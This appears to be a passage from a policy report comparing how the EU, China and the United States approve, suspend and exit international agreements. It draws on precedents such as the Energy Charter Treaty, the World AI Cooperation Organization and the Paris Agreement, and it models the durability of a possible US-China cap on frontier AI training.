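### How the EU leaves an agreement

Article 218 covers how the EU suspends an agreement but not how it withdraws from one. In practice, the institutions have withdrawn using the same procedure they use to conclude agreements. They did so for the Energy Charter Treaty, a 1994 mixed agreement that protects energy investments and lets investors take governments to arbitration. Critics argued that the treaty made closing coal mines and gas fields too expensive, and governments could not agree whether to reform it or leave.

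In July 2023 the Commission proposed that the EU and all its member states leave the treaty together. Some states wanted to stay, so governments agreed that the EU would leave but those states could remain and support a reformed treaty. Parliament consented to the exit in April 2024 by 560 votes to 43, and the Council approved it on 30 May. The treaty requires a year's notice, so the exit took effect on 28 June 2025, almost two years after the Commission's proposal. Investments made before then keep their protection for another 20 years.

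Suspending an agreement can be far quicker, because it takes only a proposal and a Council vote. On 6 September 2022 the Commission proposed suspending an agreement that made visas easier for Russians to obtain, and the Council agreed three days later. If inspectors caught China training a model in secret, the EU could respond about as quickly by suspending the AI agreement rather than leaving it.

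### Why one election is not enough

A new national government has one vote in the Council. Suppose France elects a president in 2027 who opposes an AI agreement that the EU has concluded alone. France has about 15% of the EU's population, so it would need many allies to form a qualified majority for leaving. It would also need a proposal from the Commission and very probably Parliament's consent. Until the EU left, the agreement would bind France under EU law, and the Commission could take France to court for ignoring it.

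EU law also protects agreements from later legislation better than American law, under which a later statute prevails over an earlier agreement. In the EU, international agreements rank above ordinary legislation, so the Court can strike down a regulation that contradicts one. It does this only where the agreement is precise enough for judges to apply, and it has mostly refused to test EU laws against World Trade Organization rules. The Court would be more likely to strike down a law for breaching a numerical cap on training than for breaching a general promise to develop AI safely.

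Mixed agreements give a new government more freedom to withdraw, because its country is a party in its own right. Italy left the Energy Charter Treaty in 2016, and France, Germany and Poland left in December 2023, all before the EU did. A country that wanted to end its military obligations under a mixed AI agreement could withdraw in the same way, but EU law would still bind it to the parts within the EU's competence.

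The Court can annul the Council's decision to conclude an agreement while the agreement still binds the EU internationally. In 2004 the Council used the EU's power to regulate its internal market to conclude an agreement giving American border officials data on airline passengers. Parliament had asked for the Court's opinion on the agreement, and it sued when the Council went ahead without waiting for the reply. In 2006 the Court annulled the Council's decision, along with a Commission decision that the United States would protect the data adequately, because the EU data protection law behind the decisions did not cover transfers made for public security. Since the United States could hold the EU to the agreement until a 90-day notice period ran out, the Court kept the Commission's decision, but not the Council's, in effect until 30 September. The EU gave notice and signed a replacement that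 October.

The Council used the same internal-market power to conclude the AI convention. That choice was legally safe because the convention excludes national security. An agreement meant mainly to stop a military rival from building more powerful AI would be much more open to legal challenge, even if it imposed duties only on companies.

A single member state can also block a mixed agreement by formally refusing to ratify it. Under the terms the Council recorded for the agreement with Canada, Cyprus, which has about 0.2% of the EU's population, could stop provisional application for all 27 countries by giving notice that it will not ratify. It has so far withheld that notice.

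## Approval by the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress

China approves important international agreements in a single vote of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPCSC), which has roughly 170 members and acts for the full legislature between its annual meetings. Approval requires a majority of all members and has sometimes come within a month of signature. But the Communist Party's leaders decide beforehand whether to join, and a treaty they are not ready to join can go unapproved for decades.

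### Who does what

China's Constitution divides treaty-making among three institutions. The State Council, China's cabinet, concludes agreements with other countries (Article 89). The NPCSC decides whether China ratifies or ends the important ones (Article 67), and the president carries out those decisions (Article 81). An American president can drop a treaty after the Senate has consented to it, but Chinese law doesn't give China's president that choice.

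The NPCSC set out the steps in 1990 in the Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties, which is available in Chinese and English in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (1990):

1. The Foreign Ministry, or another ministry working with it, drafts a Chinese text, and the State Council approves it. If the talks require major changes, the negotiators must go back to the State Council.
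2. China's representative signs the agreement.
3. The State Council examines the signed text and sends it to the NPCSC.
4. The NPCSC votes on ratification.
5. The president signs the instrument of ratification and the foreign minister countersigns it. The Foreign Ministry then exchanges it with the partner or deposits it.

The fourth step can take less than a week. On 25 August 2026, Vice Foreign Minister Hua Chunying presented an extradition treaty with Hungary to NPCSC members (Xinhua, *十四届全国人大常委会第二十四次会议在京举行*, 2026). Two days later, the legislature's Foreign Affairs Committee reported on the treaty, and the NPCSC's leaders sent a draft decision to the full body (Xinhua, *十四届全国人大常委会第七十二次委员长会议*, 2026).

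The party's role explains much of this speed. The NPCSC's programme for the year, *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), commits it to asking the party's central leadership for instructions on major questions in legislation. The Central Foreign Affairs Commission, a party body headed by Xi Jinping, sets foreign policy. By the time a Chinese minister signs an AI agreement, the people who could stop it will normally have approved it.

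### Which agreements need the vote

Article 7 of the 1990 law lists the agreements that must go to the NPCSC:

- treaties of friendship, peace treaties and other political treaties
- agreements on territory and borders
- agreements on extradition and judicial assistance
- agreements that conflict with Chinese laws
- agreements that the parties themselves have made subject to ratification
- other agreements that require ratification, a category the law leaves undefined

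The State Council can approve an agreement outside this list, and must do so if its own rules or the agreement's text require approval. It used this power for the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a trade agreement among 15 Asian and Pacific countries. China signed in November 2020 and deposited its approval the following April, without an NPCSC vote.

Under Article 12, the State Council also decides whether China accepts a multilateral agreement that allows countries to join by "acceptance". China joined the Kigali Amendment this way in June 2021, although the amendment requires cuts in Chinese factories' output of HFC refrigerants. In the United States, the same amendment needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

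All other agreements need neither a vote nor approval. Officials sign the agreement and file it with the State Council, or with the Foreign Ministry if a government department made it in its own name.

An AI agreement could fall into any of these classes, depending on its content and wording:

| AI agreement | Who would probably decide | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A cap on training, with foreign inspectors | NPCSC | It is political and probably conflicts with existing laws |
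| A new international AI organisation | NPCSC | China sent its own AI organisation there in 2026 |
| A binding promise to exchange safety-test results | State Council | It may need no change in the law |
| A technical arrangement between two ministries on reporting incidents | The ministries | A department can make agreements within its own powers, but must consult the State Council on major questions |

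Foreign inspections are the main reason to expect an NPCSC vote on a cap. Chinese laws on data security and state secrets restrict what companies may show to foreigners, and an agreement that overrode those laws would fall under the fourth item on the list. The United States could also make the need for a vote clear by asking for a clause making the agreement subject to ratification, which would bring it under the fifth item. The NPCSC would then publish its decision and the agreement's text in its gazette.

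### Newer rules on top of the 1990 law

The State Council supplemented the law with the *Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties*, which took effect on 1 January 2023. According to Xinhua's *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties* (2022), the measures build on existing practice and single out treaties that involve vital national interests in fields such as politics, diplomacy and the economy. A treaty limiting frontier AI would almost certainly be among them. According to the summary in China Justice Observer's *Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties*, the State Council still concludes treaties and the legislature still ratifies certain important ones.

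The Foreign Relations Law followed in July 2023. Article 10, in the English text in China Daily's *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People’s Republic of China* (2023), restates the legislature's power to ratify and denounce treaties. Articles 30 and 31, which are more important for a foreign partner, commit China to carrying out its treaties in good faith. But treaties may not contravene the Constitution, and applying them may not harm sovereignty, national security or the public interest.

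An official who wanted to turn inspectors away from a data centre could cite that last condition, but it would not excuse China's refusal under international law. *Introductory Note to Foreign Relations Law of the People's Republic of China*, by the legal scholar Zheng Tang, describes the law as an attempt to align China's foreign dealings with both its interests and its obligations. If the two conflicted over an AI inspection, Chinese officials would decide which came first.

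The 1990 treaty law remains in force after a recent review of old legislation. In December 2025 the NPCSC declared 104 laws, interpretations and decisions void and referred 35 more to the full congress, according to the NPC Standing Committee's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于法律清理工作情况和有关法律和决定处理意见的报告* (2026). The treaty law was not among them. None of the 34 bills in the 2026 legislative plan would revise it.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

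China has already taken one AI treaty through this procedure. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found it. The founding members included Russia, Brazil and Serbia, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*.

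Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam sent representatives to sign on 31 July.

The NPCSC ratified the agreement on 6 November, 113 days after the signing. Its decision, which appears in Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026), is one sentence long. At the same meeting, members adopted three new laws, revised the Water Law and amended 15 other laws, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Time for a vote, which is scarce in the US Senate, was plainly no obstacle here.

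Three days later, the Foreign Ministry said that China was the first country to ratify and that 38 countries had become founding members, as 曹 and 孙 reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation and on helping developing countries build AI capacity.

This is useful evidence of how China would classify and process an AI agreement, but much weaker evidence of how quickly it would accept a cap. The organisation will be based in Shanghai and serve a Chinese diplomatic goal, and Guo's description of its work included no limits on what Chinese companies may train.

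### From 28 days to more than thirty years

The Standing Committee usually meets every two months, towards the end of the month. It held seven sessions between late December 2025 and early November 2026. Sessions can be delayed. NPC Observer's *June–August 2025* (2025), a newsletter on China's legislature, noted that the August session had moved to September two years in a row. The Standing Committee can also hold an extra session if there is a special need. So if President Trump and President Xi signed an agreement at the G20 summit in mid-December, the Standing Committee could in principle vote on it before the new year.

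The table shows how long China has taken in practice. The first three agreements founded organisations based in China.

| Agreement | China signed | NPCSC vote | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Organization for Mediation | 30 May 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 28 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 16 July 2026 | 6 November 2026 | 113 |
| Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank | 29 June 2015 | 4 November 2015 | 128 |
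| Chemical Weapons Convention | 13 January 1993 | 30 December 1996 | 1,447 |
| Marrakesh Treaty, on books for blind readers | 28 June 2013 | 23 October 2021 | 3,039 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 24 September 1996 | None | More than 11,000 so far |

The NPCSC approved the mediation convention almost as fast as its ordinary calendar allows. China signed the convention in Hong Kong, and NPC Observer (2025) reported less than three weeks later that it was on the agenda for the June session. The NPCSC could have dealt with the AI organisation sooner, because it met in August and dealt with the Hungarian treaty then. It approved the Paris Agreement 134 days after China signed it.

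China seems to have waited to ratify the Marrakesh Treaty until it had changed its domestic law. The treaty requires exceptions to copyright so that organisations can make accessible copies of books, and China's revised copyright law, which widened those exceptions, took effect in June 2021. The NPCSC ratified the treaty less than five months later. An AI agreement that needed a new statute could be delayed for the same reason if China's leaders wanted the statute in place first.

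China can also approve an agreement before its text is final. In August 2000, while China was still negotiating its entry to the World Trade Organization, the NPCSC authorised the State Council to complete the talks and sign the agreement, and the president to ratify it. The trade minister signed on 11 November 2001 and submitted China's ratification the same day. With a similar authorisation, China could sign and ratify an AI agreement on the same day.

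By contrast, China has not ratified the test-ban treaty, which it signed two months after its last declared nuclear test in July 1996. The government had sent the treaty to the legislature by the early 2000s, and Chinese officials have repeated their support for it ever since. The NPCSC has met well over a hundred times in that period without voting to ratify it.

No opposition party is blocking China's ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, so the delay must reflect a choice by its leaders. Most outside analysts think China is waiting for the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named countries, including China and the United States, have ratified it, so China would gain little by going first. In *Social States* (2008), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argues that concern for its image was a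 large part of why China signed, even though the treaty would restrict its weapons programme. That motive is weaker after signature, since a country that has signed and stopped testing already gets much of the credit.

China's leaders could treat an AI cap the same way, signing it at a summit and then leaving it with the NPCSC until the US Congress had acted. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more encouraging precedent. The NPCSC approved it in December 1996, but China did not deposit its ratification until 25 April 1997, the same day as the United States. Similarly, under Article 10 of the 1990 law, when two countries' domestic procedures differ, neither is bound until both have finished.

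### How an agreement takes effect inside China

The Chinese Constitution does not say where treaties rank in domestic law or whether courts must apply them. Ji Hua explains in *China and Global Environmental Governance* that China does not recognise foreign relations law as a separate field, and that the relevant rules are scattered across hundreds of legal texts. A treaty's rank and whether courts must apply it therefore depend on the treaty's subject.

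The General Principles of Civil Law of 1986 (included in NUS Centre for International Law, *Compilation of provisions on treaty practice*, 2012) gave treaties priority over conflicting Chinese civil laws, except where China had made a reservation. The Civil Code replaced that law in 2021 and left out this general rule. Some other statutes still give treaties priority in their own fields, and in December 2023 the Supreme People's Court told judges how to apply treaties in commercial cases with a foreign element.

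Outside commerce, treaties have much less direct force in China. Congyan Cai (2016) found in *International Law in Chinese Courts During the Rise of China* that judges mostly apply treaties in commercial disputes. Even for World Trade Organization rules, the Supreme People's Court decided in 2002 that judges should apply Chinese law and use the international rules only to choose between reasonable readings of it. A Chinese court would be very unlikely to stop a training run because an AI agreement prohibited it. China would need domestic rules to carry out the agreement, just as the United States would need a statute.

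China can write such rules quickly. The State Council can issue regulations that bind companies and set fines without a vote in the legislature. Ministries can move even faster. In 2023, regulators published draft rules on generative AI services in April and put the final ones into force in August. Making an unlicensed training run a crime would require an amendment to the Criminal Law, but the NPCSC could pass that itself, even at the session that ratified the agreement. Changing the compute thresholds should also be easy if the agreement authorised an international body to do it. If a change required amending the agreement, Article 19 would require it to go through the original approval procedure again.

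China's State Council issued regulations on controlled chemicals in December 1995, a year before the NPCSC ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States ratified the convention first and put its domestic rules in place afterward.

Speed still depends on priorities. The November session that ratified the AI organisation also adopted China's first law on activities in Antarctica, 43 years after China joined the Antarctic Treaty. Until then, officials had relied on departmental rules. A general AI law is not close either. The 2026 legislative plan mentions AI only among projects that need more research and drafting before the NPCSC decides whether to consider them.

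China's central government decides whether the country's treaties apply to Hong Kong, after consulting the city's government. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, for example, does not apply there. An AI agreement should therefore state that it covers Hong Kong. Otherwise a company could place a large cluster of chips there, outside the cap.

### Whether a Chinese commitment would last

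Article 19 also requires China to leave an agreement by the same procedure it used to join. This rule, Koh's "mirror principle", has been written law in China since 1990, but no American court has adopted it. If the NPCSC ratified an AI cap, the State Council could not lawfully withdraw from it just by sending a letter, as an American president probably could.

The rule protects a partner less than it appears to. The same leaders who asked the NPCSC to ratify the agreement would be asking it to reverse its decision, and it could vote within about two months. The partner's main protection is political, because China has no election that could bring an opponent of the agreement to power, and Xi has led the country since 2012.

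China's leaders have seldom formally ended important treaties. The best-known case is the 1950 alliance with the Soviet Union. In April 1979 the NPCSC decided not to extend it, and it expired a year later at the end of its 30-year term. The treaty would look durable by the measures in Nyarko's study of American agreements, even though the allies had fallen out by the early 1960s and fought on their border in 1969, while it was still in force.

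Foreign critics make a related complaint about the Sino-British Joint Declaration of 1984, in which China promised that Hong Kong would keep its own legal system and freedoms for 50 years. In 2017 a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the declaration a historical document that no longer had practical significance. After the NPCSC imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in 2020, Britain declared China in breach. China rejects the charge and regards Hong Kong as an internal matter, but it has never abrogated the declaration.

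China can end less formal commitments quickly and without NPCSC approval. In August 2022 it cancelled or suspended several military and climate dialogues with the United States after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to the island. It could just as easily suspend the AI dialogue and incident channel that the two countries agreed in September 2026, which would be needed most during a crisis over Taiwan.

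Ratification would make a reversal more conspicuous, since China would have to withdraw openly or break a binding promise. But if it broke the promise secretly, few people inside the country could expose it. American officials who ignore a treaty may face lawsuits, congressional hearings and leaks to the press, whereas China has no independent courts or opposition party, and its censors control the news. The Soviet Union, also a one-party state, ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years.

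Apart from concealment by the leadership, there is a danger that Chinese companies and local officials will break an agreement that Beijing wants to keep. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas banned under the Montreal Protocol, were rising again. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, where factories were using the gas to make foam. The government cracked down, and emissions had fallen sharply by 2019.

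In that case the treaty worked because foreign scientists could detect the violation from outside China and the Chinese government then chose to act. Training a model releases no gas that a station in South Korea could measure. An American government deciding whether to trust a Chinese cap would probably gain more from access for inspectors than from any additional vote in Beijing.

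## The Paris Agreement: one agreement through all three systems

The Paris Agreement on climate change, adopted on 12 December 2015, aims to hold global warming well below 2°C and requires each country to prepare its own plan for limiting emissions, called a nationally determined contribution. The United States, China and the European Union all signed it on 22 April 2016, and all three had joined it by early October. Few other agreements allow such a direct comparison of the three systems.

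| | Domestic approval | Joined | Days after signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Acceptance by President Obama, without a vote | 3 September 2016 | 134 |
| China | NPCSC vote | 3 September 2016 | 134 |
| European Union | Parliament's consent, then a Council decision | 5 October 2016 | 166 |

The agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016, according to the United Nations' *Entry into Force* (2016). That was 196 days after the signing, only about three weeks longer than the two-party INF Treaty took.

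### The same day in Hangzhou

The United States and China took the same amount of time to join the Paris Agreement, although Xi Jinping needed a vote and Obama did not. Xinhua's *China's legislature concludes bi-monthly session, ratifying Paris Agreement on climate change* (2016) reported that the NPCSC ratified the agreement on 3 September, the last day of a six-day session. Obama had signed the American document five days earlier. The two presidents handed their documents to the UN Secretary-General in Hangzhou on 3 September, just before a G20 summit there.

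So the presidential route saved no time, because the two governments had chosen to join on a date that suited both. Either could have joined sooner, as 15 mostly small states did on the day they signed. The United States and China could also agree on a date for joining an AI agreement, so that neither was bound before the other. China also declared that the Paris Agreement applied to Hong Kong and Macao, according to the United Nations' *China* (2016). An American negotiator would want the same declaration for a cap on AI training.

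### Fifty-five countries and 55% of emissions

The agreement could enter into force only once at least 55 parties had joined and those parties accounted for at least 55% of global emissions. The emissions threshold meant that small countries could not bring it into force without the large emitters. The 22 countries that had joined by 10 August 2016 produced only 1.08% of emissions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change* (2016). The American and Chinese approvals raised that share to 39%, according to the United Nations' *Statement attributable to the Spokesman for the Secretary-General* (2016).

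Negotiators had fixed each country's share in advance. The UNFCCC's list, *Information provided in accordance with paragraph 104 of decision 1/CP.21*, gave China 20.09% and the United States 17.89%. It used the latest figures each country had submitted, which were from 2005 for China and 2013 for the United States.

The agreement could have entered into force without the United States, China or both, but losing both would have delayed it by about three years. If the United States had stayed out and all other countries had joined on the same dates, the total would have passed 55% of global emissions about five weeks later. If China had stayed out too, the remaining countries would have accounted for 62.02%. Russia's share was 7.53%, so the total would not have reached 55% until Russia joined in October 2019.

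An AI agreement could set a similar threshold using shares of the world's AI computing power. At 55%, a cap might take effect with one of the two leading countries outside it. Negotiators could set the figure much higher or name the countries that had to join, but then any one of them could hold up the agreement, as has happened with the test-ban treaty. Shares of computing power would also go out of date much faster than shares of emissions do.

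### How the EU joined before its members had finished

By 4 October, 62 parties with almost 52% of emissions had joined, according to the European Commission. The EU wanted to be a party before the next UN climate conference opened on 7 November. But Paris was a mixed agreement, and the EU normally joins such agreements only after every member state has completed its domestic approval. Only a few of the 28 had done so.

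Environment ministers therefore agreed on 30 September that the EU would ratify first, together with any members that were ready. Nobody had done this with a mixed agreement before (Agence Europe's *Council decision on EU ratification of Paris Agreement expected before 7 October*). Denmark, Ireland, Italy and Poland were concerned about the role of national parliaments. Poland, which depends heavily on coal, also wanted the EU to take account of each country's energy mix when dividing up emissions cuts. It agreed after ministers added assurances on this to a joint statement, in which they also promised that the procedure would not set a precedent (Agence Europe's *Unanimous agreement at Council for EU to ratify Paris Agreement next week*).

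Parliament consented on 4 October by 610 votes to 38, with 31 abstentions. The Council adopted its decision the next day, and the EU joined within hours, alongside Austria, France, Germany, Hungary, Malta, Portugal and Slovakia. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2016/1841* (2016) directed the other members to try to join at the same time as the EU or as soon as possible afterwards. The Czech Republic, the last to join, did so a year later.

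The EU's own ratification added nothing to the emissions total, because the list did not count its emissions on top of its members'. The seven member states added 4.57%. Canada, Bolivia and Nepal joined on the same day, but without the seven member states the total would have been about 54%.

The EU took five and a half months to approve the Paris Agreement and 20 months to approve the Council of Europe's AI convention, even though the convention required no national ratifications from EU member states. Political urgency seems to explain most of the difference. The legal basis for the Paris decision normally requires only a qualified majority, but ministers sought unanimity because the step was so unusual, so one determined government could probably have blocked the decision.

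### Writing the text around Congress

Republicans controlled the Senate, and Obama had no prospect of winning the two-thirds vote needed to approve a climate treaty. Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister who chaired the Paris conference, had said months beforehand that the deal must not need approval from Congress.

In *Legal Options for U.S. Acceptance of a New Climate Change Agreement*, the American climate policy organisation C2ES had already argued that a president would be on relatively firm legal ground accepting an agreement that was mainly procedural, could rely on existing law and elaborated the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved. Binding emissions limits or new binding financial commitments would be reasons to seek Congress's approval.

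The final text follows that description closely:

- Each country must prepare, submit and keep updating a national plan, and report on its emissions. These duties are binding.
- Each country must pursue domestic measures aimed at meeting its target, but may choose which ones.
- Rich countries must provide money to poorer ones, "in continuation of their existing obligations" under the 1992 convention.
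- No country is legally bound to meet its target. The American one was to cut emissions by 26–28% from their 2005 level by 2025.

According to C2ES's *Legal Issues Related to the Paris Agreement* (2017), a country can weaken its target without breaking the agreement, although other countries would probably criticise the change.

Much of this depended on whether a sentence used "shall", which creates an obligation, or "should", which does not. The final draft used "shall" in a provision on emissions cuts by developed countries. The American delegation delayed the end of the conference until the organisers changed it to "should". Bodansky (2016) describes the "shall" as an error in a provision that negotiators had meant to be non-binding. Negotiators also avoided calling the agreement a protocol, because that would have reminded senators of the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States had signed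 in 1998 but never ratified.

The Obama administration told Congress that it relied on several legal authorities, including the 1992 convention. *Is the Paris Agreement on Climate Change a Legitimate Exercise* (Wirth, 2016) lists two more: the president's own power to exchange information with other governments, and statutes such as the Clean Air Act.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that Obama should have submitted the Paris Agreement to the Senate. Its *Paris Climate Promise* accuses him of breaking the executive branch's 1992 promise to senators that it would submit any later agreement containing targets and timetables for cutting emissions. The best reply is that Paris differs from the kind of agreement senators had feared, because each country sets its own target and none of the targets is binding. That is a respectable legal answer, but senators who remembered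 the promise could fairly feel that the drafters had found a way around it.

Wirth, a former State Department lawyer, made nearly the opposite complaint. He thought the Americans had been too cautious, because the Clean Air Act gave Obama enough authority to accept a binding target. Later events support that caution. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* that the Clean Air Act did not authorise Obama's main plan for cutting power-station emissions. If the United States had made a binding promise based on that plan, it would have been left with an obligation and a much weaker means of meeting it.

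The Paris Agreement was drafted so that the United States could join without going to Congress. As a result, every country's target became non-binding, although the EU had been willing to accept binding ones. *Foreign Relations Law as a Bargaining Tool* examines how American negotiators used the US Constitution in the talks. Because the Senate had blocked treaties before, other governments could believe that the United States would stay out unless the emissions provisions were non-binding. American negotiators could use the same argument to weaken an AI agreement, even if Congress might have approved a stronger one.

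### Two exits and a return

Wirth predicted in August 2016 that a President Trump could abandon the American target without leaving the agreement, just by saying, "The United States changed its mind." On 1 June 2017 Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the agreement and immediately stop carrying it out.

Formal withdrawal took much longer. A country may give notice only after it has been a party for three years, and the withdrawal takes effect a year later.

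| | First membership | Second membership |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance deposited | 3 September 2016 | 20 January 2021 |
| Became a party | 4 November 2016 | 19 February 2021 |
| President announced exit | 1 June 2017 | 20 January 2025 |
| Gave formal notice | 4 November 2019 | 27 January 2025 |
| Exit took effect | 4 November 2020 | 27 January 2026 |
| From announcement to exit | 41 months | 12 months |

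Joe Biden rejoined the agreement on his first day in office, again without a vote in Congress, and the United States was outside it for only 107 days. By the time Trump returned to office, the three-year bar on giving notice of withdrawal had expired, so he could give notice within a week.

The bar on early withdrawal delayed Trump's first exit because Obama had joined so late in his presidency. An AI agreement with the same exit terms that took effect in January 2027 would bind the United States until at least January 2031, two years into the next presidency. If the next president joined one in early 2029, a successor taking office in 2033 could leave within a year. But such terms protect only formal membership. Trump was able to stop pursuing the emissions target in 2017 without breaching the agreement because it did not require the United States to meet the target.

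Some American states tried to make up for the exit. When Trump gave formal notice in 2019, 25 governors from both parties restated their support for the agreement's goals, according to *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Paris Agreement on Climate Change*. The administration had just sued California over an arrangement that let Californian companies trade emissions permits with companies in Quebec, claiming that the state was running its own foreign policy. A federal judge ruled for California in 2020.

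Rejoining the Paris Agreement will take the United States longer next time. Only members of the 1992 convention can belong to the agreement, as Just Security points out, so a later president would have to rejoin the convention first and could be back in the agreement about a month after that.

China and the EU have both stayed in the Paris Agreement. The agreement has 194 parties, and the United States is the only country to have left, according to ESG Today's *U.S. Formally Exits the Paris Agreement (Again)*. This is consistent with their approval rules, since leaving would take an NPCSC vote in China and agreement among several institutions in the EU. It does not prove that the rules kept them in, because neither has had leaders who wanted to leave.

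### Why an AI cap would be harder

A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is the kind of binding limit that the Paris drafters kept out of the agreement. Obama could also rely on an earlier treaty and environmental statutes, whereas the Senate has approved no general AI treaty and existing statutes give a president only weak authority over domestic AI training. A president who copied the Paris method could promise to report large training runs and publish a national compute limit. The United States could then join within weeks, but the next president could raise the limit just as quickly.

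Paris also let governments join first and change their laws later. Taraska and Light, two climate policy analysts, argued that the United States needed no new legislation to meet its binding duties. The EU had to revise its climate laws, as the European Commission acknowledged when it proposed joining, but its target was for 2030, so it could pass the main revisions in 2018, two years after joining. An AI cap could not give companies two years' grace, because a single large training run in that time might produce the system the cap was meant to prevent. Domestic law would have to be ready on the first day, which would remove much of the speed that made Paris impressive.

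Countries report their own emissions under Paris, and the agreement requires reviews of those reports to be "non-intrusive", so no legislature had to accept foreign inspectors inside private companies. Outsiders can also check the reports fairly well. Robbie Andrew, a climate researcher in Norway, told Carbon Brief that independent groups could come close to the official American figures for carbon dioxide even after the government stopped publishing them, as long as detailed energy data remained available. Outsiders would find it much harder to estimate how much computing power a company had used to train an AI model.

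The other parties stayed in the Paris Agreement after the American exits, but this is probably the part of its history least likely to carry over to an AI agreement. China kept selling solar panels and electric cars whether or not the United States belonged. If the United States left an AI cap, American companies could start building the systems that Chinese companies had given up, and Beijing would have a strong reason to leave too.

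## Combining routes: a fast start followed by firmer approval

Governments can use more than one approval route over the life of an agreement. A U.S. president could begin observing an AI agreement within weeks and ask the Senate or Congress to approve it later. If the vote succeeded, the partners would have an early start and a commitment that the next president would find harder to drop. If it failed, they might still have the president's original promise, unless the defeat had weakened it.

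### A model of the first five years

Suppose the United States and China agree on a text this month and want it in force for as much of the next five years as possible. A new US president takes office on 20 January 2029, about 2.1 years from now. Every input below is illustrative.

| Illustrative input | President alone | Senate treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Start (s) | 0.1 years | 1 year |
| Chance of approval (p) | 100% | 40% |
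| Chance that the new president drops it (d) | 50% | 15% |

The 50% and 15% apply to a single change of president, and match Nyarko's thirty-year figures for executive agreements and treaties only by coincidence. They are far above the 9% and 2% per term that follow from that study, because an AI cap would be much more contested than a typical agreement.

With T for the five-year horizon and h for the handover at 2.1 years, the formula is:

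expected years in force = p × [(h − s) + (1 − d) × (T − h)]

The first part in the square brackets is the time before the handover. The second is the 2.9 years after it, multiplied by the chance that the commitment survives.

- President alone: 1 × [2.0 + 0.50 × 2.9] = 3.45 years
- Senate treaty: 0.4 × [1.1 + 0.85 × 2.9] = 1.43 years
- President first, then an attempt at a treaty: 2.0 + 2.9 × (0.4 × 0.85 + 0.6 × 0.50) = 3.86 years

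The last line assumes that a failed Senate vote leaves the president's commitment unchanged. If so, seeking Senate approval can only help, and it adds about five months.

A treaty that the Senate was certain to approve would be in force for 3.565 years on average, slightly longer than the 3.45 years for the president's commitment. The treaty route therefore gives more expected time in force only if the probability of approval is above about 97% (3.45 / 3.565), and few presidents have signed an arms-control treaty with odds that high.

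Other inputs change the picture a good deal:

| Change to the inputs | President alone | Senate treaty | President, then treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.45 | 1.43 | 3.86 |
| Chance of Senate approval rises to 80% | 3.45 | 2.85 | 4.26 |
| New president drops 80% of commitments made by the president alone | 2.58 | 1.43 | 3.33 |
| Ten-year horizon, with another new president after 6.1 years | 4.98 | 2.93 | 6.27 |
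| A failed Senate vote ends the president's commitment at once | 3.45 | 1.43 | 2.33 |

Over ten years, a treaty needs only a 68% chance of approval to do better than the president's commitment, because durability matters more over a longer period. So the case for starting with the president is strongest if the next few years matter most. MIRI and others who expect AI to automate AI research soon think they do.

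### What the model leaves out

The model counts every year in force equally. But a partner that expects a reversal will offer less, so a year under a president's promise may bring weaker limits than a year under a treaty. With the original inputs, the treaty is the better choice if a year under the promise is worth less than about 41% of a year under the treaty (1.43 ÷ 3.45).

Some steps make sense for one country only if it can be confident that the other will keep complying for years. Before agreeing to dismantle a chip factory, for example, a Chinese official would want to know whether the United States would still be observing the cap after January 2029. In the model, the chance of that is 50% if the president acts alone, 64% if the president has also promised to seek Senate approval, and 85% once the Senate has approved. An official who needed 80% would refuse on the day of signature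 but might agree a year later, after Senate approval, so the agreement should schedule such steps for after the vote.

A failed vote might also damage the interim deal. Opponents would have shown their strength, and the next president could cite the defeat as a reason to leave. If failure raised the chance of the deal being dropped at the handover from 50% to more than about 73%, seeking the vote would shorten the agreement's expected life. A defeat could also weaken the president's legal position under Justice Jackson's test.

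The United States has sometimes kept to arms limits without Senate approval. Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II treaty on nuclear weapons in 1979 but asked the Senate to put it aside in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty but broadly kept to its limits until 1986. The United States also refrained from nuclear tests for more than two decades after the Senate rejected the test-ban treaty. But in both cases the limits applied to the government's own armed forces. Companies that had agreed to a voluntary AI cap might abandon it much more quickly after a defeat in the Senate.

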